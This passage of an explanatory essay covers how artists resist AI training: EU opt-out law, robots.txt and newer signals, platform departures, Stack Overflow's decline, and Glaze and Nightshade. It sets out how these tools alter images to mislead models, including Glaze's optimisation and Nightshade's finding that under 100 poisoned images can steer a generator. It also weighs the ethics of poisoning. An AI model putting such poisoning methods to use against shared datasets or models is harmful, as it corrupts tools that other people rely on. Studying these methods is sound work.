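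Heft and Zhang Jingna are working together on Lantern, a tool that would make a digital fingerprint of an artist's picture, look for matches in newly published datasets and tell the artist where they turned up. Artists would still have to get any copies removed. By late August Zhang Jingna had raised $70,000 for legal action against the scrapers.

### Where an opt-out has legal force

In the European Union, an opt-out can have legal force. The Copyright Directive of 2019 has two exceptions for text and data mining, the computer analysis of large amounts of material. Under Article 3, research organizations and cultural institutions may copy works for scientific research, and rights holders cannot opt out. Article 4 lets anyone copy works they can lawfully access, for any mining purpose, unless the rights holder has expressly reserved that right. For material on the open web, the directive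 gives "machine-readable means" as an example of how to do this.

Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU to have a policy for finding and respecting reservations made under Article 4. Liu and colleagues noticed that popular sites added more crawler rules after the Act came into force in August 2024. Site owners may have expected the Act to give these rules more weight, though the timing alone does not prove it.

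The directive does not define "machine-readable", so courts have had to decide what qualifies. Robert Kneschke, a German photographer, sued LAION for downloading one of his pictures from a stock photo site whose terms prohibited automated copying. In September 2024 a Hamburg court ruled for LAION under the research exception, but suggested that a sentence in ordinary language might be machine-readable because AI software can now interpret it. The appeal court also ruled for LAION in December 2025, but found that the site's prohibition was not machine-readable with the technology of 2021, when LAION copied the picture.

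The publisher DPG Media had used robots.txt to disallow several AI crawlers by name. In October 2024 an Amsterdam court held that this did not reserve its rights against HowardsHome, a news-monitoring company whose crawler was not on the list. On that reading, an illustrator who disallows only GPTBot and CCBot may not have reserved any rights against anyone else.

The European Commission's code of practice for AI developers, published in July 2025, commits companies that sign it to obeying robots.txt and other widely used machine-readable signals. Signing is voluntary, and Meta refused. In December 2025 the Commission began consulting on which other signals should count.

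In 2023, Spawning introduced ai.txt, a file that site owners can use to say which kinds of media are available for training. A crawler reads robots.txt when it visits a site, but a developer's software would read ai.txt when it is about to download a picture for training. An illustrator could therefore change their mind after a catalogue of links such as LAION's came out and still stop later downloads. This works only if the software checks the file, and Liu and colleagues found it unclear how ai.txt was any more enforceable than robots.txt. Other researchers have since proposed a different format with the same name.

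Japan and Singapore have broad copyright exceptions for computer analysis, with no right to opt out comparable to Europe's. In the United States, the legal effect of an artist's refusal depends on whether courts treat training as fair use.

### Meta's objection form

The General Data Protection Regulation gave Europeans who used Facebook and Instagram another way to refuse, because it lets people object to some uses of their personal data. In June 2024 Meta told these users that it would train AI on their public posts unless they filled in an objection form. The form asked them to explain how the training would affect them, which suggested that they needed a good reason to object. Meta did not offer Americans the same choice.

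The privacy group noyb complained to regulators in 11 countries, and Meta paused its AI training plan at the request of Ireland's data protection authority. Meta revived the plan in April 2025 with a simpler opt-out form that did not require an explanation. A court in Cologne refused to stop the training, which began on May 27.

Meta's objection form was easier to use than robots.txt, and because Meta controlled both the posts and the training, it could match an objection to an account. But the objection applied only to Meta, and the company warned that it might still use information about people who had objected if it appeared in someone else's public post. An illustrator who had objected could do little about a fan account that shared the same drawings.

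### New standards

A site owner can use robots.txt to say which crawlers may visit, but not how the pages may be used. An illustrator, for example, might want a company to list a picture in search results but not train AI on it. Several groups have tried to make such distinctions possible.

In 2025 Cloudflare introduced Content Signals, an extra line in robots.txt such as "Content-Signal: search=yes, ai-train=no". A third signal covers using a page as material for an AI answer. *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO* (2026) notes that Cloudflare said it would add the line for customers whose robots.txt it manages. This could spread the signal quickly because those customers would not have to do anything.

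The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets many of the internet's technical standards, formed a working group on AI preferences in 2025. Its draft covers similar choices about training, AI output and search. Hutiri and colleagues note that owners could apply these choices to a single page or picture as well as to a whole site. Some people who want to keep the web open have criticised the work. In a June 2026 article on Techdirt, Tori Noble accused some companies of trying to write their business models into internet standards. Noble accepted that AI bots could overload small websites, but argued that restrictions would also harm journalists, security researchers and the Internet Archive. Longpre and colleagues had raised a related concern in 2024 that publishers trying to block AI companies were also blocking archives and researchers.

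Really Simple Licensing lets website owners ask AI companies for payment. An owner adds a line to robots.txt that points to a file of licence terms, which can include a fee each time a crawler fetches a page or an AI answer draws on it. Reddit, Yahoo and Medium backed the scheme at its launch in September 2025, but no major AI developer had promised to pay by then. The first official version came out that December.

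All three schemes let owners say more precisely what they want, and may make it harder for developers to claim they didn't understand. But the schemes work only if developers comply, and most artists still depend on a platform or hosting service to send the signal.

### The argument over defaults

Developers defend opt-out mainly by saying that they could not write to the owners of billions of pictures. OpenAI told a British House of Lords committee that it could not train leading models without copyrighted material, because copyright covers almost every kind of human expression. In May 2025 Nick Clegg, a former Meta executive, said that asking everyone first was unworkable, and that Britain would kill its own AI industry if it alone required this. The British government was then proposing an opt-out rule.

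Artists say that opting out puts the work on the wrong party. Illustrators who did not ask to take part would have to learn about each registry, tag and form and keep up with new ones, while the developers who chose to collect billions of pictures have staff and software to handle them. In *Off By Default*, a protest picture posted on ArtStation, art_of_pilgrim argued that training "should be on an opt-in basis only", because otherwise the site was protecting its relationship with AI companies rather than its users.

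Opting out also does not cover copies posted by other people. In *Pinterest's doubling down on Generative AI threatens to alienate tabletop artists* (September 2026), Girdwood wrote that Pinterest would train on pictures users had already uploaded. Pinterest let people opt out, but Girdwood argued that this did not protect artists whose pictures other users had saved and reshared.

The two sides also disagree about the law, and practical arguments about scale cannot settle that disagreement. American developers maintain that training is fair use, which would make honoring an opt-out voluntary. If it is not fair use, developers need permission before they train on a work.

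Openly licensed collections help show what developers would lose under a strict opt-in rule. The Common Pile paper reports that two language models trained on its openly licensed text performed about as well as older models of the same size. So developers can build useful models from material that its makers have already agreed to share, at least for text. It is much less certain that they could build the strongest current models that way.

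Hutiri and colleagues object to both defaults because each gives the artist only a single yes or no to training. An artist who agrees may lose track of the work, because developers can train new models on an old model's output, and after a generation or two nobody can trace whose work they derive from. Refusing rules out every use, including ones the artist might have welcomed.

One proposal would treat creators as opted out until they agree, and let them attach conditions to their agreement. An AI agent would compare each request with those conditions before the model produced anything. For example, a singer might let fans make a birthday song in the singer's voice but refuse advertisements and political messages.

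Such a check would give artists some control over imitation of their style, which copyright mostly does not. It would work best when a user names the artist. If the user only describes the style, the software would have to identify whose work the request resembles, which is harder. Artists would also have to rely on the developer to run the check, and most of the artists in Liu's survey who were new to robots.txt did not trust AI companies to respect even that. People who run a downloaded model such as Stable Diffusion on their own computers could leave the check out.

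## Altering images to hinder training

Tags and crawler rules work only if developers choose to obey them. In 2023 and 2024, researchers at the University of Chicago released two free programs, Glaze and Nightshade, for artists who did not want to rely on this. Both programs slightly change a picture before the artist posts it, so that a model trained on the picture learns something false. The researchers designed Glaze to stop people from copying an individual artist's style, and Nightshade to damage general image generators.

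### Style mimicry

Image generators can imitate well-known artists because their training data includes many pictures captioned with those artists' names. A user could ask for a painting "in the style of Greg Rutkowski", a Polish artist. Most illustrators have too few pictures in the data for this to work.

Somebody can copy a lesser-known artist's style by fine-tuning a model, which means training a finished model further on a small set of new pictures. *Glaze* (Shan, Cryan and colleagues, 2023) reports that 20 pictures can be enough and that the training takes less than 20 minutes on a cheap graphics card. The model learns to link the artist's name with the colours, lines and brushwork in those pictures, and can then draw things the artist never painted in a similar style. Whoever fine-tunes the model can also give it away, as a Reddit user did after copying the American artist Hollie Mengert.

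Scientific American's *Artists Are Slipping Anti-AI 'Poison' into Their Art. Here's How It Works* reports that several would-be clients of Mignon Zakuga, who illustrates book covers and makes art for video games, left a waiting list and used generated images instead. The images often resembled Zakuga's work, though the resemblance does not prove that anyone had fine-tuned a model on it.

Glaze began in 2022, when the artist Kim Van Deun emailed Ben Zhao's laboratory in Chicago to ask whether Fawkes, its program for protecting photos from facial recognition, would also protect art. It would not, according to Chicago magazine's *The Great AI Art Heist*. Van Deun also told the researchers about a town hall meeting on AI that the Concept Art Association was planning, and Zhao offered the laboratory's help there.

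### How Glaze changes a picture

An image generator has a component called a feature extractor, which turns each picture into a list of numbers describing its content and appearance. Two pictures that look the same to a person can have quite different lists. Glaze looks for a change to the picture that a person will barely notice but that changes the list a lot.

The program first chooses a target style that differs from the artist's own. It compares the artist's pictures with more than 1,000 candidate styles, such as Monet's impressionism, by measuring the average distance between the lists of numbers that represent them. It then picks a style at random from those between the 50th and 75th percentiles of distance. If the target were too similar, a viewer might not notice that an imitation had gone wrong.

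Next, Glaze makes a temporary copy of the picture in the target style. A realistic dragon might become the same dragon, in the same pose, as Van Gogh could have painted it. The artist does not post this copy. Glaze uses it to work out the "cloak", the small change that it will make to the original:

$$\min_{\delta_x}\ \mathrm{Dist}\big(\Phi(x+\delta_x),\ \Phi(\Omega(x,T))\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad |\delta_x|<p$$

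The original picture is $x$, the cloak is $\delta_x$, the target style is $T$, and $\Omega(x,T)$ is the temporary copy in that style. The feature extractor $\Phi$ turns the cloaked picture and the copy into lists of numbers, and $\mathrm{Dist}$ measures the distance between the two lists. $|\delta_x|$ is an estimate of how visible the cloak is to people, and $p$ is its maximum allowed value. Glaze brings the model's representation of the dragon as close as possible to that of the Van Gogh version while keeping the estimated visible change within $p$.

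In practice the program combines the goal and the limit in a single score and adjusts the picture 500 times to reduce it:

$$\big\|\Phi(\Omega(x,T))-\Phi(x+\delta_x)\big\|_2^2+\alpha\cdot\max\big(\mathrm{LPIPS}(\delta_x)-p,\ 0\big)$$

LPIPS estimates how visible the cloak is. The second term is zero while the cloak stays within the limit and grows once the cloak exceeds it, and $\alpha$ sets the term's weight. In the team's tests, cloaking a picture took just over a minute on a powerful graphics card and about seven minutes on an ordinary processor.

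The temporary copy is the main advance over Fawkes. Earlier cloaks changed all the numbers in a picture's list at once, including those describing objects and their positions, and so used most of the permitted change on features unrelated to style. Because the copy shows the same dragon in the same place, it differs from the original almost entirely in style.

A model fine-tuned on cloaked pictures should therefore produce a mixture of the artist's style and the target. University of Chicago Magazine describes one imitation of work by Karla Ortiz, a concept artist who worked with the team. Ortiz paints realistic figures with strong contrasts, but the imitation was an abstract swirl that vaguely resembled a Van Gogh.

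### What artists thought of the results

Shan and colleagues thought artists were the best judges of whether an imitation had succeeded. They surveyed 1,156 artists and asked 151 of them to take part in a longer follow-up. The team fine-tuned models on pictures by four living artists and 195 historical ones, and showed participants imitations of 13 of these artists. Participants saw four originals beside four imitations and rated Glaze's protection on a five-step scale. The team counted a rating of "successful" or "very successful" as a success.

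The success rate in artists' ratings was 93.3% for Stable Diffusion with Glaze and 4.6% without it. The 4.6% is reassuring, because many of these artists wanted a program like Glaze to work and might have been generous. The rate stayed above 92% when the team uploaded cloaked pictures to a commercial service that imitates styles, and was 87.2% when only a quarter of an artist's pictures were cloaked. It remained above 85% when the team tried several countermeasures that a mimic might use.

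An imitation could fail in these tests because it looked bad, even if it still had something of the artist's style. Counting that as a failure makes sense for an artist worried about losing commissions, since few clients want an ugly picture, but it makes less sense for one who objects to the imitation itself. The team also chose the countermeasures, so the 85% is weak evidence about methods the team had not thought of.

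Artists were willing to tolerate visible changes. More than 92% would have posted pictures with the cloak used in the tests ($p=0.05$), and almost a third accepted a plainly visible one four times as strong. Many already posted watermarked or low-resolution copies.

The Glaze website warns that the program is "not a permanent solution". It does little to protect styles that a general model can already imitate, such as Van Gogh's or those of popular anime. Its changes are also more visible on flat colours and smooth backgrounds. A mimic can still use pictures that an established artist posted before Glaze existed.

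### Nightshade

Glaze protects against people who fine-tune a model on one artist's work. In January 2024 the Chicago team released Nightshade to discourage companies from training general models on pictures without permission. *Nightshade* (Shan, Ding and colleagues, 2023) explains that a poisoned model would behave differently for everyone who uses it.

Glaze interferes with what a model learns about an artist's style, while Nightshade interferes with what it learns about a concept, such as a car. An altered picture of a car still looks like a car to a person, and its caption is accurate, but to the model it resembles something else, such as a cow. After training on enough of these pictures, the model generates cows when users ask for cars.

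Shan and colleagues reported that fewer than 100 altered pictures could control what Stable Diffusion XL, then the newest version of the generator, drew for a particular request. Even 10,000 protest signs would have been a negligible part of LAION-5B, but they argue that altered pictures should be compared with the number of pictures of one concept, which is much smaller than the whole collection. In a LAION collection of 600 million pictures, "dragon" appears in 0.049% of captions, or about 294,000.

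The team updated a finished model with 50,000 ordinary pictures plus the 100 altered ones, so the experiment did not directly test the altered pictures against the 294,000. If dragons were as common among the ordinary pictures as in the larger collection, only about 25 would have had captions mentioning them, and the altered dragons would outnumber those four to one. The test is realistic because companies do update models this way. But it does not show how many altered pictures artists would need if a company trained a new model from scratch on billions of images. The team also tested a model trained from scratch, but on a much smaller collection.

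The damage spread to related requests. When the team poisoned "fantasy art", the model also got worse at drawing dragons. After the team poisoned 250 concepts with 100 pictures each, the model did badly even on requests the team had not targeted. Those 25,000 altered pictures would have been a third of all the pictures in the update.

People who alter their images would do better if they agreed on a plan, as in the collective-action experiments on résumés. Shan and colleagues imagine Disney altering its pictures of Cinderella and coordinating with other companies to alter pictures of mermaids.

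People downloaded Nightshade 250,000 times in its first five days. That is a good measure of artists' anger, but it does not show how many altered pictures they posted or whether a company trained on them. Nobody seems to have shown that Nightshade has damaged a commercial image generator.

### When trainers adapt

Later research found that these protections weaken once the people training a model adapt to them. Hönig, Rando and colleagues tested Glaze and two similar programs in *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI* (2024) and concluded that all three gave artists "a false sense of security". They think the problem is inherent because artists cannot change the protection on copies that others have already downloaded. Someone who wants to imitate an artist can keep those copies until a way around the protection appears.

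Hönig and colleagues had to use paid online workers as judges because most of the artists they approached did not want to take part in a study of the programs' weaknesses. A few artists agreed that the researchers had successfully imitated their styles. In 2025 another team found significant weaknesses in both Glaze and Nightshade, which had together been downloaded almost nine million times by then, according to the University of Cambridge's *AI art protection tools still leave creators at risk, researchers say* (2025).

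Hönig's group had warned the Chicago team before publishing, and the team responded with a new version of Glaze. In a reply on the Glaze website, the team accepted some of the findings but objected to what it took to be the paper's message, that imperfect protection is worse than none. It argued that people use virus scanners and spam filters even though attackers sometimes get past them, and that artists understand they will have to update Glaze and treat their pictures again.

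The comparison with spam filters is imperfect. Last year's spam hardly matters once a company has improved its filter, but an update to Glaze cannot protect pictures that a mimic already has, and those may be useful for years. Some artists would mind this less. In the team's survey, more than 81% said their style had changed over their careers, and half of those were less worried about people copying their old work.

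The harm from a false sense of security depends on what artists would otherwise have done. An artist who would have posted an image anyway loses a few minutes and a little picture quality by using Glaze, but one who posts it only because of Glaze may be worse off. Over 95% of the surveyed artists already posted their work online, which suggests that the first case is more common.

The Chicago team also makes a more modest argument for the programs. MediaNama (2024) quotes it as saying that Nightshade's goal is "not to break models" but to raise the cost of training on unlicensed data. Artists get what they want if a company notices altered pictures and throws them out, but they gain nothing if it can cheaply undo the changes and train on the pictures anyway. A company with billions of pictures might have to check all of them to find the altered ones, and at some point it could be cheaper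 to pay artists for clean copies. Nobody seems to have measured these costs, so it is hard to say whether artists are near that point.

Even a little extra work may deter some individuals from training on cloaked images. In a 2026 study, Zhang and colleagues searched pro-AI and mixed Reddit communities and found only 31 posts about removing or bypassing cloaking, or training on cloaked images. However, people who get around Glaze may not post about it.

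### What people on Reddit discussed

The same study gives the broadest picture of how much attention these programs get among AI's opponents. It covers 931,640 posts from 25 Reddit communities between November 2022 and June 2026. Twenty-one are devoted to opposing, supporting or arguing about AI, and the other four discuss it more generally. The researchers used keywords and then a language model to find 3,312 posts about a concrete action against AI. They call these posts "actions", although many only discuss a program or ask how to use it.

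In the 21 communities devoted to the conflict, 55.8% of the 1,678 actions targeted crawling or training data, and most of these involved altering images. The percentage is probably an overestimate, because the keyword search found nearly every post that named a program but missed most posts that did not.

The researchers classified only 4.6% of the 3,312 actions as data poisoning. They counted most posts about Nightshade, the program people mentioned most, as image cloaking because it works by altering images. Counting all 465 mentions of Nightshade as poisoning would raise the share to as much as 19%. Most of the other poisoning posts were about poisoning training data in general or about Poison Fountain, a service that feeds crawlers text and code with deliberate mistakes. Its developer wrote more than half the posts in its Reddit community, so the service may have had few active supporters.

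A language model, which the researchers had checked against human judgements, classed 30.0% of posts in the communities devoted to the conflict as toxic (rude or disrespectful enough to drive people away), compared with 4.4% in the general communities. The rate was 35.6% in pro-AI communities and 29.1% in anti-AI ones, a difference that could be due to chance. Two thirds of the toxic posts in pro-AI communities attacked AI's opponents.

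Of the people who posted about actions against AI, 27.4% had also written a toxic post, compared with 11.4% of all authors. But they posted more in general and tended to belong to more hostile communities. After adjusting for both, Zhang and colleagues found that they were less likely to have written a toxic post than other members of the same community. Many of their posts only exchanged information about a program.

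### Is poisoning fair?

In the pro-AI communities, the researchers found 14 posts that criticized cloaking, poisoning or traps for crawlers. None objected to these methods in principle, and two said that artists were free to use them. Breen, in *This Free Tool 'Poisons' AI Models*, reports that some other critics likened Nightshade to illegal hacking. But an artist who uses Nightshade changes their own picture, which developers can choose whether to copy, and doesn't break into anyone's computer. According to The Week's *Nightshade*, Zhao has compared using the tool to putting hot sauce in your lunch because somebody keeps stealing it.

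That comparison suits Glaze, which affects only people who train a model on the artist's pictures, but it suits Nightshade less well. Someone who steals a lunch eats it himself, whereas if Nightshade damaged a popular generator, its users would get the wrong pictures without having taken anything. They might never see the damage, since a company would probably test a new model before releasing it and could go back to the previous version. The company would then bear the cost, as the artists intended. A small group of volunteers building an open model would find it harder to pay to train it a second time.

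Poisoning can also harm people who share data for research. *Train in Vain* (2026), which proposes a similar protection for code, recommends telling people that the data has been altered and giving a clean version to those with permission to train on it. It advises against using the method by default in collaborative open-source projects. An illustrator could follow the first suggestion by putting a NoAI tag on a picture altered with Nightshade, and a developer who respected the tag would not be harmed. But LAION's catalogue does not record these tags, so a student who used it to download the picture would get no warning.

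The harm to shared collections seems small so far. Zhang and colleagues found 564 documents from a poisoning service and two crawler traps in the pages Common Crawl collected in the first half of 2026. A single month's release can hold more than two billion pages.

Poisoning is harder to justify when people may act on a model's output. An image generator that draws a cow instead of a car is a nuisance, but wrong code or false research data could do serious damage. *Distributed Denial of Science* (2026) studied how false datasets could mislead AI systems that do research. The researchers kept the poisoned data off the public internet and advised against using the method "under any circumstances".

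An article in The Conversation (2026), which Stuff (2026) republished, places data poisoning in a tradition of workplace sabotage that includes hotel workers putting salt in sugar bowls. It warns that poisoning could hurt people who rely too much on AI. The hotel workers' sabotage similarly affected guests. *Hijacking Text Heritage* (2026) is more sympathetic, describing data poisoning as a response to unequal ownership and the exploitation of people's data, though it insists that any resistance be nonviolent.

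*I Just Don't Want My Work Being Fed Into The AI Blender* (2026), a study of queer artists, reports that some fan-fiction writers wrote sexually explicit stories to make their work less suitable for training. This method is easier to defend because it deceives nobody, and readers who dislike such stories can skip them.

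## Leaving platforms, locking pages and posting less

People who object to how companies use their work can stop supplying it. An illustrator can move to a site that bans AI training, a fan-fiction writer can hide stories from visitors without an account, and a programmer can stop answering questions. If users never post an answer, moderators have nothing to restore, and artists don't need to cloak pictures they keep offline. But withholding new work doesn't affect the copies that developers already have.

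Leaving a platform can also hurt the people who do it, because most of them post their work to be seen. An artist who leaves Instagram disappears from clients' feeds as well as from Meta's training data, while Meta loses only a few hundred pictures out of billions. Leaving therefore makes sense as part of a large joint protest, or for someone who only wants to keep their own work out of the training data.

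### Cara's growth in June 2024

When word spread in the spring of 2024 that Meta would train AI on public Instagram and Facebook posts, many artists told their followers to look for them on Cara, a portfolio site Zhang Jingna had launched the year before. Cara grew from about 40,000 users at the start of June to about 650,000 a week later. Meta offered Europeans a form for objecting, but Americans who wanted to keep new pictures out of the training had to make their accounts private or stop posting.

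Cara was not ready for the sudden traffic, which brought Zhang Jingna a hosting bill of about $96,000. Instagram pays for its servers with advertising. Cara charges its members nothing and, according to Nanda, was still in its test phase in August 2026 and depended on Zhang's own money and members' donations.

By then Cara had 1.5 million registered users. More than 600,000 had joined in that one week of June 2024, and fewer than 900,000 in the two years since. Registrations are a poor measure of how many people still post, and many artists seem to have opened a Cara account without closing their Instagram one. Keeping both was sensible, because Instagram had more than two billion users, including people who buy prints and commission portraits, while Cara's users are mostly other artists. The three scrapes of August 2026 showed that moving to Cara did not keep artists' pictures out of datasets.

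### X's new terms

In October 2024 the social network X published new terms, effective November 15, under which users license their posts for training AI models. X was already training its chatbot, Grok, on public posts unless users switched off a setting, but the new wording made the permission explicit. Many artists announced they were moving to Bluesky, a similar network. On the day X's terms took effect, Bluesky said it did not train generative AI on its users' posts and had no plans to.

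Bluesky grew from about 13 million users at the end of October to 20 million on November 19. Most of the newcomers probably joined for reasons other than the AI clause. X's owner, Elon Musk, had campaigned for Donald Trump, who won the US presidential election on November 5, and X had recently changed its blocking feature so that blocked people could still read a user's posts. The registration figures do not show how many artists came because of the clause.

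Bluesky's promise also covered only what Bluesky itself did. Anyone can read the network's public posts in bulk, and by the end of November a Hugging Face employee had published a collection of a million of them for machine-learning research. The employee removed it after complaints, and other people then published larger ones.

### Meta's postponed terms

Meta faced a second wave of departures in autumn 2026 over a planned change to its terms of service. *Artists quitting Instagram, Facebook over AI fears* (2026), a CNN report republished by BNN Bloomberg, draws on interviews with more than a dozen artists. Some had left Meta's platforms or were thinking of it, some had paused posting, and others were turning to Patreon or Substack, where creators can charge their followers.

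News outlets described Meta's planned terms differently. According to 凤凰网's *AI仿作播放5000万次，被抄的艺术家只能看着它继续抄* (2026), the terms would have let Meta collect material from other websites for AI training without permission. InternetUA's *Художники йдуть із Facebook та Instagram через використання їхніх робіт* (2026) stresses artists' pictures and styles and ordinary users' photos. If Meta may collect pictures from other websites, an illustrator who closes an Instagram account but keeps a public portfolio elsewhere gains little by leaving.

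Samantha Waldron, who co-founded a photography studio in Wisconsin, deleted the studio's Facebook pages, removed most of its Instagram posts and took down every link to outside sites. Megan Wimberley, the founder of Cowgirl Artists of America, began deleting all her Meta accounts. On October 22, Wimberley called for a "Meta blackout", in which artists would post nothing from October 30 to November 6.

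Meta had planned to introduce the terms on October 30. It moved the date to November 20, then on November 5, during the blackout, postponed them indefinitely, saying it wanted to keep talking to the people concerned. InternetUA credits pressure from artists. That is plausible given the timing, but neither outlet says how many people took part, and artists were not the only people with reason to object. Wimberley had warned mothers that they might be licensing pictures of their children to Meta. The postponement left the existing terms in force, so Meta could go on training on public posts.

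For people who sell through Instagram, leaving can mean giving up their main source of customers. Nicole McKay, who handles artist relations for an American association of artists and craftspeople, told CNN that these sellers had to choose between protecting their work and keeping their livelihood. Nancy Chen, a Canadian potter who attracts buyers with videos of pots being made, worried that the videos would help to train AI.

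Leaving a platform may even help impostors. Matty Burnham, a British watercolour painter, found that somebody was making AI versions of his paintings and selling them through fake profiles on Facebook and Instagram. Andrew Scott, an artist in New York, wrote to an imitator who admitted using his work as a starting point for AI videos, one of which had 50 million views. The imitator unfollowed Scott and carried on. If Burnham or Scott closed their accounts, buyers searching for them on Instagram might find only the imitations.

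### Locked stories on Archive of Our Own

Fan-fiction writers on Archive of Our Own (AO3) had the less drastic option of locking a story, the fans' term for restricting it to logged-in readers. Common Crawl and similar crawlers do not log in, so they cannot reach locked stories. AO3 holds millions of stories about characters from existing books, films and games. A nonprofit, the Organization for Transformative Works, runs it with volunteers, and writers may not sell their stories there.

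More writers began locking their stories, so that only logged-in users could read them, after noticing in late 2022 and 2023 that language models reproduced the conventions of fan fiction well enough to raise suspicions that they had been trained on it. The nonprofit that runs AO3 had found stories from the site in Common Crawl's archive, and in December 2022 it asked Common Crawl not to crawl the site. In May 2023 it suggested locking to worried writers, but warned that this would not stop every scraper. AO3 accounts are free, and anyone with one can copy locked stories.

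In the spring of 2025, a Hugging Face user published a dataset of about 12.6 million works from AO3, which included everything the user could download without logging in. The nonprofit that runs AO3 sent a takedown notice under American copyright law, and Hugging Face disabled the dataset. The uploader contested the notice and put copies on other sites.

Locked stories were not in the dataset, a rare sign that a protective measure had worked. The scraper had taken what was easiest to collect. But writers who locked their stories only after hearing about the dataset were too late, because other people already had the file.

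Writers who lock their stories lose readers rather than income. People without an account cannot open a locked story, and getting an account means waiting for an invitation. Search engines cannot list the story either. This matters to writers who work for comments from strangers, though less than losing customers matters to a potter. It also affects new writers more than popular ones, whose readers mostly have accounts already.

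### Artists who refuse generative AI

Taylor, Mire and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University examined such choices in *I Just Don't Want My Work Being Fed Into The AI Blender*. Between March and May 2024, they interviewed 15 queer artists in the United States, recruited through Reddit and Twitter, for about an hour each. The artists included illustrators, fan-fiction writers, a game developer, a potter and several people who crochet or embroider. Ten were trans, non-binary or gender non-conforming, and those who gave their ages were between 20 and 33.

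The recruitment notice invited both positive and negative views of AI, but most respondents disliked AI. The average attitude was 2.13 on a scale from 1 (strongly dislike) to 5 (strongly like), and most respondents never used it. Taylor and colleagues do not present the respondents as typical of queer artists or of artists in general.

Many participants refused to use AI out of solidarity with the people whose work had trained it, and one felt guilty for having once asked ChatGPT to explain a technical idea. Some pointed out undisclosed AI pictures in their communities. One participant described fan-fiction writers who put "please don't use this for AI training" above their stories without expecting it to stop anyone.

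Only one person in the study described withdrawing from the web altogether. "I don't put my art online anymore," said this artist, who now shared it "person to person". This was the most complete protection any participant had found, but it limited the artist's audience to people they knew. The artist also worried about pictures on a forgotten Tumblr blog from 2013, and did not trust companies to respect an opt-out.

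Only one of the 15 lived mainly from art, and several made things chiefly as gifts for friends. They can withdraw without losing their main source of income, but people who sell prints to strangers mostly cannot. A protest based on withholding work will therefore tend to lose the people whose income is most at stake.

The study also describes pressure on artists to publish more. As AI pictures spread, people began accusing human artists of using AI, and participants knew fan artists who had started to film themselves drawing as proof that they didn't. Publishing more to avoid suspicion conflicts with posting less to avoid training.

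Some participants thought asking permission would make AI more ethical, but one still feared that a model trained with consent might produce pictures that insulted people. A few liked the strange images of early generators and regretted that newer ones looked more realistic. Several blamed cost-cutting employers more than the technology. Their refusal was partly about training data, but also about jobs and the purpose of art, so an opt-out alone would not have satisfied them.

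### Did artists upload less?

If many artists held back their work, uploads to art sites should have fallen. In *At the edge of a generative cultural precipice*, Porres and Gomez-Villa (2024) looked for a drop between January 2021 and October 2023. They sampled 250 artists with more than 2,000 followers from ArtStation and DeviantArt, and added Danbooru, a large collection of anime pictures. Uploads fell on ArtStation and rose on DeviantArt and Danbooru.

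Porres and Gomez-Villa then split the artists into "seniors", who had uploaded something before January 2022, and "juniors", who started later. To stop busy uploaders from dominating, they counted at most one upload per artist per month. Seniors became less active and juniors more active. They think established artists were afraid of theft, first by sellers of NFTs (digital ownership certificates) and then by AI developers, while newer artists were using generators to work faster.

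The split itself could produce much of this pattern, even without AI. The seniors are people who were already active at a certain date, and over time some of them will lose interest, change jobs or move to another site. The juniors start at zero by definition, so their number can only rise at first. Porres and Gomez-Villa call their paper work in progress and say that it needs a more thorough analysis to rule out other causes.

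The New York University study of Lofter and Graffiti Kingdom is better suited to testing whether resentment reduces posting, because the two platforms changed their AI policies in opposite directions. Image generators were available to everyone throughout, so posting on Lofter most likely fell because the platform launched its own. This is fairly good evidence that resentment can have this effect, at least on a site whose users can go elsewhere.

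### Stack Overflow's questions

The most dramatic fall in contributions happened at Stack Overflow. Cornelißen (2026), in *Stack Overflow unter 1.000 Fragen im Monat*, gives monthly counts from the network's public database:

| Month | New questions |
|---|---|
| March 2014 (the peak) | 207,169 |
| November 2022 (ChatGPT's release) | 109,120 |
| December 2024 | 17,915 |
| December 2025 | 4,166 |
| June 2026 | 1,705 |
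| September 2026 | 969 |

The database excludes deleted questions, so the count for a month shrinks as moderators delete more of them. The count for July 2026, for example, fell from 1,442 to 1,175. These deletions don't change the overall trend, which is a fall of more than 99% since ChatGPT's release.

The table is weak evidence of a large data strike, although the dates and the users' complaints fit one. Moderators stopped work in June 2023, and contributors protested against the OpenAI deal in May 2024. But the table counts questions, and the people with the strongest grievance wrote the answers. Programmers who are angry about unpaid work for OpenAI will stop answering, whereas people who need help with a broken program ask wherever they can get it fastest.

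The number of known protesters is also far too small. About 1,500 people signed the strike letter. If every one of them had asked a question a month on Stack Overflow before the strike and none afterwards, they would account for

$$\frac{1{,}500}{109{,}120-969}\approx 0.014=1.4\%$$

of the fall since November 2022. Many more people may have left quietly, without signing anything. Still, they would have to outnumber the known protesters many times over to explain most of the decline.

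### Measuring the effect of ChatGPT

Almost half of the drop in monthly questions since 2014 had happened by November 2022, when ChatGPT was released. Simply comparing the site before and after the release would therefore overstate ChatGPT's effect, because it would include losses that were coming anyway.

del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs (2024), in *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms*, dealt with this by comparing Stack Overflow with four similar sites where ChatGPT should have mattered less. Two were Stack Exchange's Mathematics site and MathOverflow, which is for research-level mathematics. The free version of ChatGPT was still poor at advanced mathematics at the time. The others were the Russian-language Stack Overflow and Segmentfault, a Chinese site for programmers, because OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT in Russia or China and people there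 needed a workaround to use it.

The researchers counted questions and answers each week from January 2022 to May 2023 and fitted this model:

$$\log(\mathrm{Posts}_{p,t})=\alpha_p+\lambda_t+\beta\,\mathrm{Treated}_{p,t}+\varepsilon_{p,t}$$

Here $\alpha_p$ is the usual level of activity on site $p$, and $\lambda_t$ covers whatever affected all the sites in week $t$, such as holidays. $\mathrm{Treated}_{p,t}$ is 1 for Stack Overflow after ChatGPT's release and 0 otherwise, and $\varepsilon_{p,t}$ is what the model leaves unexplained. The coefficient $\beta$ is the change on Stack Overflow that the other sites did not share. Its estimated value is −0.163, which means an average fall of $1-e^{-0.163}$, or 15%, over the six months. The gap widened as more people took up ChatGPT and settled at about 25% by the end of April 2023.

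The researchers assume that, without ChatGPT, activity on Stack Overflow would have changed in step with activity on the other sites. The sites had followed similar trends before ChatGPT's release, and the result held when the researchers allowed each site its own trend. They consider 25% a minimum because some people in Russia and China did use ChatGPT, which would have reduced activity on the comparison sites too. The average fall for questions alone was 10%, but this result is less certain.

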